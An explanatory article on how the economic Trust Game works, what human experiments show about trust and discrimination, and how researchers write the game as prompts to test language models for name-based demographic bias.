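# Using the Trust Game to test language models for demographic bias

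## How the Trust Game works and what each role measures

The Trust Game is a two-player experiment that economists use to measure trust and reciprocity by how much money the players send each other. One player, the investor, decides how much of a starting sum to send to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee then decides how much, if any, to send back. In recent years, researchers have written the game as text for language models. They give the players names that suggest a gender and a race, then check whether the amounts change with the names.

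Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) ran many such games in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*. In one set, the investor was Mr. Burns, who had $10, and the trustee was a woman who had $2 and a surname such as Diallo, Mensah or Smalls. The researchers had Phi-2, a small model that Microsoft released in December 2023, predict how much Mr. Burns would give her. Only the trustee's surname changed between games, but the predicted amount ranged from $4.52 to $5.13. They chose all of these surnames to suggest a Black woman, so the 61-cent range shows variation within one group and doesn't show whether groups differ.

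### How a language model arrives at an amount

A language model processes text in small units called tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. When a researcher gives the model a text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot writes its answers by picking one token after another according to these next-token probabilities. In an example from Wei and colleagues, only the tokens "True" and "False" make sense after a true-or-false question, so a researcher can compare their probabilities.

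The Trust Game prompt in that study ended with a dollar sign, leaving the model to fill in a whole number from 0 to 10. Phi-2's $4.52 is an expected amount, the average of the eleven possible numbers weighted by their probabilities.

Phi-2 is a base model, which means it was trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. For example, Llama2-13B-Chat is the instruction-tuned version of the base model Llama2-13B. The chatbots most people know are instruction-tuned.

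### Rules, payoffs and the selfish solution

Papers also call the Trust Game the investment game, and some call the investor the trustor, the sender or the proposer. The rules are the same. Let E stand for the investor's starting sum, x for the amount sent and y for the amount returned. The investor can send anything from nothing to E, and the trustee can return anything from nothing to 3x. They finish with:

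- investor: E − x + y
- trustee: starting sum + 3x − y

Suppose both players start with $10 and the investor sends $5. The trustee receives $15 and now holds $25. If the trustee returns $7, the investor finishes with 10 − 5 + 7 = $12 and the trustee with 10 + 15 − 7 = $18. Together they have $30, up from $20, because each dollar sent adds two dollars to the joint total. If the investor sent all $10, the total would be $40. The amount the trustee returns changes how the total is split but not its size.

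Economists find the solution for selfish players by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. The trustee decides last and loses every dollar returned, so a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, whatever the investor sent. An investor who foresees this knows that y will be zero and the final payoff will be E − x. That payoff is largest when x is zero, so the investor sends nothing. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium because neither player could do better at any stage by choosing differently. It is a poor outcome for the pair, who end up with $20 when they could have had $40. The reasoning assumes that both players are selfish, that each knows this about the other, and that there is no second round in which a good reputation could be useful.

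An investor who expects some money back faces a different calculation. The return ratio, r, is the share of the tripled money that the trustee sends back, or y divided by 3x. Putting 3rx in place of y, the investor finishes with

E − x + 3rx = E + (3r − 1)x

which is more than E only if r is above one third. At exactly one third the investor gets back the amount sent and the trustee keeps the whole gain. A trustee who returns half of the tripled money turns each dollar sent into $1.50.

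If the investor expects the same ratio back whatever the amount sent, the expected payoff rises or falls linearly with x. An investor who wanted only the highest expected payoff would then send all $10 when expecting a ratio above one third, and nothing when expecting a lower one. An investor who sends $4 or $6 is also influenced by something else, which could be caution, kindness, or a belief that trustees treat large and small amounts differently.

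### What people do

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran the original experiment, reported in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, to find out whether people would trust a stranger without any practical reason to do so. Their design ruled out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment. The investors sat in one room and the trustees in another, each with ten one-dollar bills. The procedure was double-blind: the players did not know whom they were playing with, and the experimenters could not tell who had made which decision. Croson and Buchan (1999) used a similar procedure with envelopes and monitors in *Gender and Culture*. They explain that people who know an experimenter is watching may behave as they think the experimenter expects. Experiments that give the other player a name, whether with people or with models, deliberately give up part of this anonymity.

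Of the 32 investors, 30 sent money, and the average across all 32 was $5.16. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, lists the individual amounts. Five investors sent all $10, six sent exactly $5, and ten sent between $1 and $4.

Trustees returned $4.66 on average, so investors lost an average of 50 cents. Trustees sent back about 30 per cent of the tripled money, slightly less than the one third investors needed to break even. According to EconPort, however, investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average and those who sent $10 got back $10.20, so the overall loss came from investors who sent other amounts.

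Two accounts of the experiment report the trustees' returns differently, but both can be right. Croson and Buchan say that 24 out of 32 trustees returned money. EconPort covers only the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than $1, and reports that 12 of them returned nothing or $1 while another 12 returned more than the investor had sent. Only 30 trustees received any money, so if 24 returned something, six kept everything. At least six of the 12 who returned nothing or $1 must then have returned $1. Returning $1 out of $6 or more is hardly reciprocity, so the count of 24 makes the trustees look more generous than they were.

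Investors' willingness to send money does not seem to come simply from failing to think the game through. Berg and colleagues ran a second version in which 28 new pairs first read a summary of the earlier pairs' results, which showed that many trustees had kept the money. The new investors still sent slightly more than the earlier ones, $5.36 on average, and this time they got back $6.46. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, also used a questionnaire to prompt people to reason strategically. To their surprise, none of their variations lowered the amount invested.

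Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent half of their money, and the mean return ratio was 0.372. If that is a share of the tripled money, investors gained about 12 cents on each dollar they sent. The standard deviation was 0.114, so a return ratio below one third is not unusual. Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount sent depends on details of the set-up, such as whether the other player is a person or a simulation. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, compared 20 language models with Johnson and Mislin's return figures for humans.

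Comparing return figures across papers takes some care because researchers divide by different amounts. This matters most when the trustee starts with money. Croson and Buchan divide the amount returned by everything the trustee holds, including the starting sum. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) do the same in *The determinants of trust*. In their study of 7,236 people in six countries, investors sent 60 per cent and trustees returned 34 per cent. Including the starting sum lowers the break-even point below one third. For example, an investor who sends $5 to a trustee with $10 breaks even when the trustee returns $5 out of $25, or 20 per cent. Lim and Yu (2015), in *Aging and wisdom*, point out that in many replications the trustee starts with nothing. In those games, dividing by the trustee's total holdings gives the same figure as dividing by the amount received.

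### Why the amount sent is more than trust

The amount sent, x, can reflect generosity and attitudes to risk as well as trust, and x alone cannot separate these motives. Most papers still treat a large x as a sign of trust. But an investor may send money without expecting any back, because the stranger will receive three dollars for each one sent. Another may be confident of a fair return and still send little because they dislike risk. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, made this objection to all the experiments that had used the game on its own.

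Two simpler games help separate the motives. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who makes no decision. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but in a meta-analysis that Lim and Yu review, about 64 per cent of dictators gave something. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A selfish responder would accept a single cent, but proposers offer around 40 per cent on average, and responders often reject lower offers.

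An offer in the Ultimatum Game may come from fear of rejection as much as from generosity. The Dictator Game is a better comparison because the recipient can't reject the offer or send money back. Cox therefore proposed running the ordinary Trust Game alongside a version in which the experimenter still triples the money but the trustee can't return any of it. The amount investors send in that version measures generosity, and any extra they send in the ordinary game measures trust.

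In the 2000 draft, investors sent $6.00 in the ordinary game and $5.81 when nothing could come back. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it was not clear evidence of trust. The published 2004 article reached a different conclusion. EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Investment Game* reports that 26 of 32 investors sent money in the ordinary game and 19 of 30 did so when there could be no return. The statistical comparison of the amounts showed that investors were trusting as well as generous. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) and *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with people recruited online and also found trust among investors.

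Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, instead had the same 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play a dictator game, a dictator game with tripling and a Trust Game. The students also made six choices between a gamble and a sure payment, and the investors wrote down how much they expected to get back. On average, investors sent 45 of their 100 units in the Trust Game, while students gave 24 in the tripled dictator game.

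Background characteristics and attitude to risk together accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in the amounts sent. Adding the return that each investor expected raised this to 58 per cent, adding generosity in the tripled dictator game instead raised it to 31 per cent, and adding both raised it to 62 per cent. Expectations mattered most in this sample, but only 36 per cent of the investors who sent money expected to make a profit.

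Kovacs and colleagues found the opposite order of importance in a much larger and more representative sample. Giving in a dictator game explained about 10 per cent of the variation in amounts sent, and expected return explained under 5 per cent. The two teams probably disagree partly because they asked about expectations differently. Ashraf and colleagues asked investors what they expected back from the amount they had just chosen to send. Kovacs and colleagues argue that this mechanically links the two answers, so they asked everyone about the same amount, 5 units out of 10. But their dictator game had no tripling, so it matched the investor's choice less closely, and 82 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. The exact mixture of trust and generosity is therefore uncertain, but neither study supports reading x as trust alone.

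Attitude to risk explains little of how much people send. Ashraf and colleagues found no reliable link between people's choices over gambles and the amount they sent. Kovacs and colleagues found that people who picked riskier gambles sent more, but risk tolerance accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation. Gambles may be the wrong test, because some people may mind being betrayed by a trustee who keeps all the money much more than losing a coin toss through bad luck.

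### What the return ratio measures

The trustee's position is simpler. The investor has already moved, so the trustee faces no risk and is in effect playing a dictator game with money that someone else supplied. Researchers usually take the return ratio as a measure of trustworthiness, or of reciprocity, meaning the wish to repay kindness with kindness. Generosity again confounds the measure, as does a preference for equal outcomes.

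A trustee who wants only that both players finish with the same amount will return a larger share when the investor sends more, just as a trustee who rewards trust would. Suppose the trustee starts with nothing and the investor with 100 units. If the investor sends 20, the amount is tripled, so the trustee has 60 against the investor's 80 and returns nothing. If the investor sends 30, the trustee has 90 against 70 and returns 10, or 11 per cent of the tripled money. If the investor sends all 100, the trustee returns 150 out of 300, or half. When Ashraf and colleagues accounted for preferences of this kind, the apparent effect of reciprocity disappeared.

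Cox also had a control for trustees. They held the same sums as in the ordinary game, but the investor had no choice about sending the money, so there was no kindness to repay. The 2004 article reported that trustees returned more when the investor had chosen to send the money, which suggests some reciprocity. Neither Mayo and colleagues nor Drucker and colleagues could reproduce this half of the result online. A high return ratio is good evidence that a trustee shares money, but much weaker evidence about why.

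A difference between groups can also appear in one role but not the other. Croson and Buchan had 186 students in China, Japan, Korea and the United States play the game anonymously. Men and women did not differ reliably in how much they sent as investors, but as trustees women returned 37.4 per cent of what they held and men 28.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues asked their models only how much the investor would send, so their study does not test the trustee's decision.

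## Deciding what a difference between named players would show

Belief-based discrimination means treating a group differently because of what one expects its members to do. Taste-based discrimination means treating it differently out of liking or dislike, regardless of those expectations. In a Trust Game, investors may send less to one group than to another because they expect its members to return less, or because they care less about how its members do. Either motive can produce the same gap, so a researcher who finds that a model gives less to players with certain surnames can't tell why from the gap alone. Economists have worked on this problem with human players since the late 1990s, and researchers can use their experimental designs with models.

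In *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2022) distinguish statistical discrimination, which is based on accurate beliefs about a group's average behaviour, from discrimination based on mistaken stereotypes.

A small difference in belief can have a large effect on the amount sent. Suppose an investor expects players from group A to return 40 per cent of the tripled money and players from group B to return 30 per cent. Only the return expected from group A is above the one-third break-even point, so an investor who cared only about money would send everything to A and nothing to B, even if they disliked neither group.

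### Comparing the Trust Game with a dictator game

Most later work builds on *Discrimination in a Segmented Society* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001). The players were Israeli students, who learned the other player's ethnic origin from a typical name. Some names suggested an Ashkenazic background (a family from Europe or North America), and others an Eastern background (a family from North Africa or the Middle East), which other papers call Sephardic or Mizrahi. In the Trust Game, investors sent significantly less money to men of Eastern origin than to Ashkenazic men.

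Fershtman and Gneezy then had students play a dictator game, where the giver's expectations are irrelevant. If the investors had disliked Eastern men, dictators should have given them less too. The dictators did not, and Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the mistrust came from a mistaken stereotype.

In the ultimatum game, the discrimination reversed, favouring Eastern men. Fershtman and Gneezy attributed this to a different stereotype, that Eastern men are more likely to reject a low offer, which gives proposers a reason to offer them more. The same name can therefore lower the amount in one game and raise it in another, even if the player likes the person equally in both.

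Only men discriminated, and only against other men. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) lists the study among those that found no general tendency to trust one's own group more.

The invented amounts below show how the two games can be used together. In each case, a player with $10 is paired with someone from group A or group B.

| Case | Trust Game: A / B | Dictator game: A / B | Likely explanation |
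|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 / $4.00 | $2.50 / $2.50 | belief |
| 2 | $5.00 / $4.00 | $3.00 / $2.00 | taste |
| 3 | $5.00 / $4.00 | $2.70 / $2.30 | some of each |
| 4 | $5.00 / $5.00 | $3.00 / $2.00 | dislike, offset by a favourable belief |

A researcher who ran only the Trust Game would see the same $1.00 gap in cases 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the dictator gap from the Trust Game gap gives a rough measure of the part that comes from beliefs. That part is $1.00 in case 1, zero in case 2 and $0.60 in case 3. In case 4 the Trust Game shows no gap, although players give group B a third less in the dictator game, where they have nothing to gain. The subtraction gives minus $1.00, which means players expect better returns from B than from A.

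The subtraction is only rough, partly because an ordinary dictator game doesn't triple the amount sent. Cox's version does, so it is a closer match. Dictators may also give for reasons other than liking. Feldman and colleagues include pity, admiration and a sense of indebtedness, so a group that people look down on could still receive generous amounts out of pity.

Some people may also mind being cheated by a member of one group more than by a member of another. This aversion would lower the amount sent in the Trust Game and leave the dictator game unchanged, so it would look like a belief that the group is less trustworthy. Polipciuc tested for the aversion among students whose university had randomly assigned them to social groups, one month and eight months after the groups formed. The students were no more averse to betrayal by outsiders than by members of their own group. But these groups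 were new and had no history of hostility, so the result may not extend to ethnic groups.

### When liking and trust point in opposite directions

Case 4 resembles what Feldman and colleagues found in a representative sample of 1,078 Jewish Israelis. Each participant had 10 shekels in a dictator game and another 10 in a Trust Game, with a different partner in each. The partners were computer programs, each with a name and home city that suggested a secular Ashkenazi man, a woman, a Mizrahi man, an Arab or an ultra-Orthodox Jew.

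Ultra-Orthodox partners received 4.25 shekels on average in the Trust Game, about 12 per cent more than the other partners. In the dictator game they received 3.17 shekels while women received 3.52, and the men in the sample gave women 32 per cent more than they gave the ultra-Orthodox. Participants may have taken religious observance as a sign of honesty without feeling warmth towards ultra-Orthodox partners. Arab partners received the least in both games, a pattern closer to case 2.

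The dictator results are weaker than these comparisons suggest. Across the whole sample, the average gifts to the five kinds of partner did not differ significantly. Each average came from about 200 people, and individual gifts varied widely, so the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 shekels or more, which is 12 per cent of the average gift. It could have missed a smaller gap, so finding no gap in the dictator game does not prove that dislike plays no part.

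Feldman and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the original Israeli findings were stable. Men still sent Mizrahi partners about 13 per cent less than they sent other partners in the Trust Game, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.06). Discrimination in this sample was not confined to men. The amounts women sent varied reliably with the partner's group, mostly because they sent Arab partners only 2.88 shekels, while the variation in men's amounts could have been due to chance.

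### Measuring beliefs directly

A researcher can also ask investors what they expect to get back. Kudashvili and Lergetporer (2019), in *Do Minorities Misrepresent Their Ethnicity to Avoid Discrimination?*, did this with 758 pupils aged 12 to 17 at six schools in Tbilisi, Georgia. Armenians are a minority there, and first names almost always identify a person's ethnicity. Each investor had 10 tokens, worth two Georgian lari each in gift vouchers, and saw a list of ten first names, either all Georgian or all Armenian, that included the trustee's. The list protected the pupils' anonymity and made it less likely that one unfamiliar name would mislead investors. In a questionnaire afterwards, every investor linked the list to the right ethnicity.

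Georgian investors sent 5.2 tokens to Georgian trustees and 4.0 to Armenian trustees. After making their decisions, they guessed how much the trustee would return and earned extra tokens for a good guess. They expected about 0.8 tokens less from an Armenian than from a Georgian who had received the same amount. Armenian trustees actually returned a little over half a token less. Kudashvili and Lergetporer conclude that the discrimination rested at least partly on accurate beliefs.

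The investors' expectations were roughly accurate, but the Armenian trustees knew that the investor was Georgian. They may have returned less because they were less generous in general, or because they disliked Georgians or resented being mistrusted. Only the first explanation would mean that Armenians return less whoever the investor is.

In another version of the game, Armenian trustees could first send the investor a list of Armenian names that included their own, a list of Georgian names, or nothing. Of these trustees, 43 per cent falsely claimed a Georgian name when the investor was Georgian, and none did when the investor was Armenian. The option to send a list halved the average discrimination, and Georgian investors who saw a false list expected more money back. The names had evidently affected how much investors sent by changing how much they expected to get back.

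A gap in what trustees return is more likely to reflect taste than a gap in what investors send, because trustees move last and have no need to predict anything. Cettolin and Suetens (2019), in *Return on Trust is Lower for Immigrants*, ran the game with a representative sample of the Dutch population and found that native Dutch trustees returned up to 12 per cent less to non-Western immigrants than to other native Dutch people. Among trustees who said they disliked ethnic diversity, the difference was up to 23 per cent. A test that covers only the investor's decision misses this sort of discrimination.

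### The nameless baseline

A gap between two groups also doesn't show whether investors are favouring one or penalising the other. A nameless baseline, the same game with a player who carries no demographic cue, can help tell which. For example, if investors send $5 to A and $4 to B, sending $5 to the nameless player would mean they are penalising B, while sending $4 would mean they are favouring A.

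*Discrimination and Nepotism* (Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven, 2002) used this comparison in Belgium and Israel. In Belgium, the investors were students at one Dutch-speaking (Flemish) and one French-speaking (Walloon) university. Each had 2,000 Belgian francs, about $46, though the researchers paid out only one student in 50. They told each investor that the trustee studied at a specific Flemish or Walloon university, or only that the trustee studied at another Belgian university. In Israel, the investors were students at an ultra-Orthodox college in Jerusalem. Each had 200 shekels, and the trustee came from another ultra-Orthodox college, a secular college, or an unnamed one.

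| Investors | To their own group | To the other group | To an unidentified trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish (of 2,000 francs) | 1,009 | 536 | 1,050 |
| Walloon (of 2,000 francs) | 1,200 | 745 | 1,120 |
| Ultra-Orthodox (of 200 shekels) | 133.2 | 94.1 | 95.0 |

All three groups of investors sent more to their own side, but they did not all treat an unidentified trustee the same way (last column). Belgian students treated that trustee like one of their own, so they were discriminating against outsiders. Ultra-Orthodox students treated that trustee like a secular one, so they were favouring insiders, which Fershtman and colleagues call nepotism.

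Hiding the trustee's group would make treatment more equal in both Belgium and Israel. Every franc or shekel sent triples in value, so it would also raise the total earnings of the Belgian pairs, but the Israeli pairs would earn less because ultra-Orthodox students would no longer send each other extra.

The baseline works only if the nameless player is neutral. Ultra-Orthodox Jews made up about 9 per cent of Israel's population, so an investor could reasonably assume that an unidentified student was secular. Fershtman and colleagues therefore told another 28 investors that the trustee was equally likely to come from either college. These investors sent 99.6 shekels on average, still close to the amount for a secular trustee. If they had averaged what they would send to each group, the figure would have been about 114. With so few investors, however, the 14-shekel difference could easily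 be due to chance, so the case for pure nepotism is weaker than it looks in the table. Language models present a similar difficulty, because a model that has read mostly about one group may treat a player without a name as a member of that group.

Fershtman and colleagues also checked whether the mistrust was profitable. Among students who sent at least 1,500 francs, Flemish students made an average profit of 54 per cent when matched with a Walloon and 19 per cent when matched with another Flemish student, so they had no financial reason to send Walloons less. Walloons made 48 per cent with other Walloons and 17 per cent with Flemish students. Fershtman and colleagues take these profits as evidence of taste, since sending money to the other group was still profitable. But the investors could not see these profits when they chose, and they would have sent the same amounts if they had mistakenly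 believed that the other group would keep the money. A dictator game with the same students would have helped to distinguish taste from mistaken belief.

### What the human evidence says on average

Polipciuc summarises two meta-analyses of group bias. One, by Balliet and colleagues (2014), found that investors in Trust Games discriminate more than givers in dictator games, which suggests that investors' beliefs, as well as their tastes, contribute to discrimination. The other, by Lane (2016), found that discrimination is strongest between groups that are socially or geographically separated.

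Lane also counted cases, where a case is one group's treatment of another. Studies designed to separate belief from taste included 60 cases in which both could have played a part, and 26 of them showed neither. Of the other 34, 20 concern investors in Trust Games. The investors treated the other group worse in ten of these, seven times from taste alone, once from belief alone and twice from both. They treated the other group better in the remaining ten, nine times from taste and once from belief.

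Taste may dominate these figures partly because of how researchers measure it. Many count as taste whatever gap remains after accounting for stated beliefs, so a poor measure of beliefs will make taste look larger. The even split in direction is harder to attribute to measurement. People have no general tendency to send outsiders less, so there is no reason to expect a model to copy one.

The effect of the gender of the person who decides needs to be kept separate from the effect of the recipient's gender. *Sex Differences in Trust and Trustworthiness*, a meta-analysis of Trust Games with 17,082 participants in 23 countries, looks at the person who decides. It reports that men send more than women, by 0.22 standard deviations, but that the difference in how much men and women return (0.09) is not significant. The higher return ratio that Croson and Buchan found among women does not appear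 to be a general pattern. The difference in sending is small. It would come to about 0.57 shekels out of 10 in the Trust Game that Feldman and colleagues ran, where women sent 0.59 shekels less than men.

The recipient's gender seems to matter less. In *Strategic Interactions and Gender Cues*, researchers randomly disclosed or withheld the other player's gender in trust and ultimatum games. Disclosure had no detectable effect on average. The estimates for particular pairings, such as men playing with women, were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

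Given these findings, the gender difference to expect depends on whether the prompt varies the sender or the recipient. If a model predicts that Ms. Chen will send $4.50 where Mr. Chen would send $5.00, it roughly matches the human data. There is little support in those data for a prediction that Mr. Burns will send 50 cents less to Ms. Chen than to Mr. Chen.

### Using people as a benchmark for a model

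Whether a model should match human bias depends on its use. Suppose a researcher uses a model to simulate the Tbilisi experiment by predicting what the Georgian pupils sent. The correct predictions are 5.2 tokens for Georgian trustees and 4.0 for Armenian ones. Predicting 5 tokens for both might look fair, but it would be a failed simulation because it omits the difference in the pupils' behavior. Predicting 5.2 and 2.0 would also fail because it exaggerates their prejudice.

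Now suppose the model is the investor and decides how much to send. If it sends Armenians 1.2 tokens less, it discriminates exactly as much as the pupils did. The pupils' beliefs were fairly accurate, but that does not make the model's decision acceptable. Fershtman and colleagues point out that societies often forbid statistical discrimination even when it would be efficient. For example, most forbid health insurers to set prices by ethnic origin, although they let car insurers set prices by age.

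The wording of the prompt helps to show which standard applies. In a third-person prompt, the model predicts what a named player will do, while in a first-person prompt it makes its own decision. Wei and colleagues asked how much Mr. Burns would give, so their amounts are predictions, and checking them would require data on real people in Mr. Burns's position. But if a lender asks a model to predict who will repay and then lends accordingly, the prediction becomes a decision, and any group differences it accurately reflects affect real applicants.

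Human experiments also help a researcher judge whether a gap is large. The gap in Tbilisi was 12 per cent of the starting sum, and the gaps in Belgium and among the ultra-Orthodox students were between 19 and 24 per cent. A researcher can read a model's probabilities to several decimal places and may find a consistent gap of a few cents on $10, which is tiny by human standards. The human figures are probably higher than is typical, though, because the researchers deliberately chose societies with known divisions. Even so, Fershtman and colleagues mention an experiment in Belgium, by Bouckaert and Dhaene, that found no discrimination between small-business managers of Turkish and Belgian origin.

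For the same reason, a benchmark from one place and time can't replace one from another. Israeli results differed between a student sample around 2000 and a national sample two decades later, and none of these experiments shows how Americans would treat a Ms. Diallo or a Ms. Smalls. To check a simulation of American investors, a researcher would need to run the game with real American investors and the same surnames.

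## Writing the game as a prompt

A researcher can ask a model several questions about one round of the Trust Game, and the answers are evidence of different things. The researcher can ask the model to predict what a named investor will do, to decide for itself, to decide while playing a character, or to estimate the outcome as an outside observer. Each prompt below would come after the same statement of the rules.

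| Framing | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Third person | Mr. Burns has $10 and Ms. Diallo has $10. How many dollars will Mr. Burns send to Ms. Diallo? |
| First person | You have $10 and Ms. Diallo has $10. How many dollars do you send to Ms. Diallo? |
| Persona | You are Mr. Burns, a 52-year-old accountant in Ohio. You have $10 and Ms. Diallo has $10. How many dollars do you send to Ms. Diallo? |
| Outside observer | You are an economist studying this game. Mr. Burns has sent $5, so Ms. Diallo has received $15. What fraction of the $15 will she send back? |

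In the third-person version, the model predicts what Mr. Burns will do. Suppose it predicts that he will send $5.00 to Ms. Baker and $4.50 to Ms. Diallo. The model may associate the name Diallo with being less trustworthy, or it may be predicting that a man like Mr. Burns would be prejudiced. Either could produce the same amounts. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used third-person prompts for an ultimatum game. It warns that a simulation may also reproduce the biases of the people who wrote the model's training text, an unrepresentative group, instead of the behaviour of the population.

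Changing the investor's name helps show whether the model is portraying particular investors. Wei and colleagues used both White men and Asian women as investors. Phi-2 predicted a reliable overall advantage for female trustees only when the investors were Asian women, so its predictions depended partly on the investor.

With a first-person prompt, the model isn't playing a character like Mr. Burns, whose prejudice it could be portraying, so a difference in the amounts it gives to different names is better evidence about its own decisions. But the money is imaginary, and the question may look like a test of fairness. A model that gives every name the same amount might still treat the names differently in a task where an even split is not the obvious answer.

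When the prompt assigns a persona, the answer shows how the model plays that kind of person. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this framing in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* with 53 characters, each with a name, age, job and background. To vary the other player, they replaced "player" with a phrase such as "male player" and kept the statement that neither player knows who the other is. A model assigned an identity tends to resemble outsiders describing that group more than it resembles the group's members, a known weakness of personas that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) discuss in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They suspect this is because training text mentions people's identities mostly when someone else is writing about them.

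The outside observer's answer comes closest to measuring belief, because the observer predicts what the trustee will return and has no money at stake. To separate belief-based from taste-based discrimination, a researcher could ask for this prediction alongside the first-person decision. If a model sends Ms. Diallo less than Ms. Baker but predicts the same return from both, belief is unlikely to explain the difference.

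Yan and colleagues asked models to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher. They listed what trustees had returned in five earlier games and asked what fraction the next trustee would return. A computer used the answer to simulate five new games, which went into the next prompt, for 30 rounds in all. Because each prompt held only five games, the starting figures soon stopped affecting the answers, which settled around the model's own expectation, usually within 20 rounds.

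Yan and colleagues then gave the investor an identity, such as a doctor, an AI, Mark Zuckerberg or Malala Yousafzai. GPT-4.1's average estimate of the return ratio ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across these identities. The investor would lose about 11 cents on each dollar sent at the lowest ratio and gain about 34 cents at the highest.

### Do the framings agree?

A model's predictions about a group can differ from what it does when it plays members of that group. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness to experience would affect the amount an investor sends. The same models then took the roles of 50 investors with different combinations of traits.

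The researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with their order in the role-play, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions also exaggerated how much the traits mattered. In all three models, the share of variation explained by openness differed by more than 50 percentage points between the predictions and the role-play.

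These correlations are rough. Citizenship, for example, had only two values, so its correlation could only be 1 or −1, and a small change in the two averages could flip it. The models are also old and fairly small, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might be more consistent. But the role-play prompt told the model to base its action on the character's profile, which should have made the traits matter more.

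Yan and colleagues found somewhat better agreement in GPT-4.1. They showed it one earlier game, had it decide as the trustee, and predicted its decisions from the estimates it gave as an observer. The predictions correlated with the decisions at 0.82, but a calculation that started with no expectation reached 0.79. Most of the agreement therefore came from the earlier game in the prompt, although using the model's estimates reduced the typical error in the return ratio from 0.16 to 0.12.

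Grammatical person can also matter outside economic games. In *CLASH* (2025), a test of how models judge high-stakes dilemmas, performance fell significantly when the questions changed from third person to first person. A researcher who finds a gap with a third-person prompt needs to run a first-person version before drawing conclusions about the model's own decisions.

### The Wei prompt line by line

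The third-person prompt in the Wei study has seven parts. With Mr. Burns and Ms. Diallo as the players, they are:

1. an instruction to read a scenario and answer a question
2. the starting sums, $10 for Mr. Burns and $2 for Ms. Diallo
3. a statement that Mr. Burns can pass some of his money to a banker
4. a statement that the banker will give Ms. Diallo three times that amount
5. a statement that Ms. Diallo may send back some of the money she received
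6. the question of how much Mr. Burns will pass to the banker
7. the beginning of the answer, which breaks off after a dollar sign.

Wei and colleagues added the banker, who is not in the original game, to make the scenario easier for models to interpret. But the model is now predicting a payment to a banker, and that word may introduce ideas about finance that have nothing to do with Ms. Diallo. The banker appears in every game, so the role alone can't favour one surname. It could still raise or lower all the amounts, which would make them harder to compare with what people send.

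The prompt names the investor five times and the trustee three times, and uses one pronoun for each, so changing "Mr." to "Ms." means changing the pronoun too, or the two won't match. The prompt sensibly avoids the word "trust". Economists try to keep instructions neutral because small hints can change what people do. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment in which adding a note that the recipient "relies on you" made people more generous.

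The prompt also leaves out some of the original conditions, including that the players are strangers and will play only once. A model could treat Mr. Burns and Ms. Diallo as colleagues or neighbours, and it might do so more readily when both surnames suggest the same background. A gap in the amounts passed could then reflect that assumption. Adding a sentence saying that the players have never met and never will would make this less likely. The prompt also leaves out that Mr. Burns may pass nothing or everything, and "some of his money" suggests an amount in between.

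The unfinished answer suits a base model because a number naturally follows a dollar sign, whereas the model might follow a question mark with another question. For the instruction-tuned models, Wei and colleagues put the scenario and question in the user's message and began the model's reply with the same unfinished sentence. In both cases the model has to produce an amount immediately. Xie and colleagues instead had their models write out beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Written reasoning can show whether the model mentions the other player's group, but the model could also identify the purpose of the test while reasoning.

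### Why the starting sums matter

Many Trust Games give both players $10. Wei and colleagues gave the trustee only $2 so that the investor would have the option of making the two players equal. If the investor passes x dollars, the investor keeps 10 − x and the trustee holds 2 + 3x. These are equal when

10 − x = 2 + 3x

which gives x = 2. Passing $2 leaves both players with $8. An investor who wants equality and expects nothing back would therefore pass $2, and a researcher who reads the amount sent as trust would count those $2 as trust.

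| Amount sent | Holdings from $10 and $2 | Holdings from $10 and $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 and $2 | $10 and $10 |
| $2 | $8 and $8 | $8 and $16 |
| $4 | $6 and $14 | $6 and $22 |
| $10 | $0 and $32 | $0 and $40 |

If both players start with the same sum, they stay equal when the investor sends nothing. A wish for equality therefore can't explain why the investor sends money unless the investor expects some of it back, but generosity still can.

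The unequal sums also change how much an investor can expect to get back. Suppose the investor sends $4 and the trustee wants both players to finish with the same amount. If they start with $10 and $2, they hold $20 between them after the transfer, so the trustee returns $4 and the investor breaks even. If they both start with $10, they hold $28, so the trustee returns $8 and the investor gains $4. If a model's transfers depend on what a fair-minded trustee would return, they could be smaller in the Wei version without indicating less trust.

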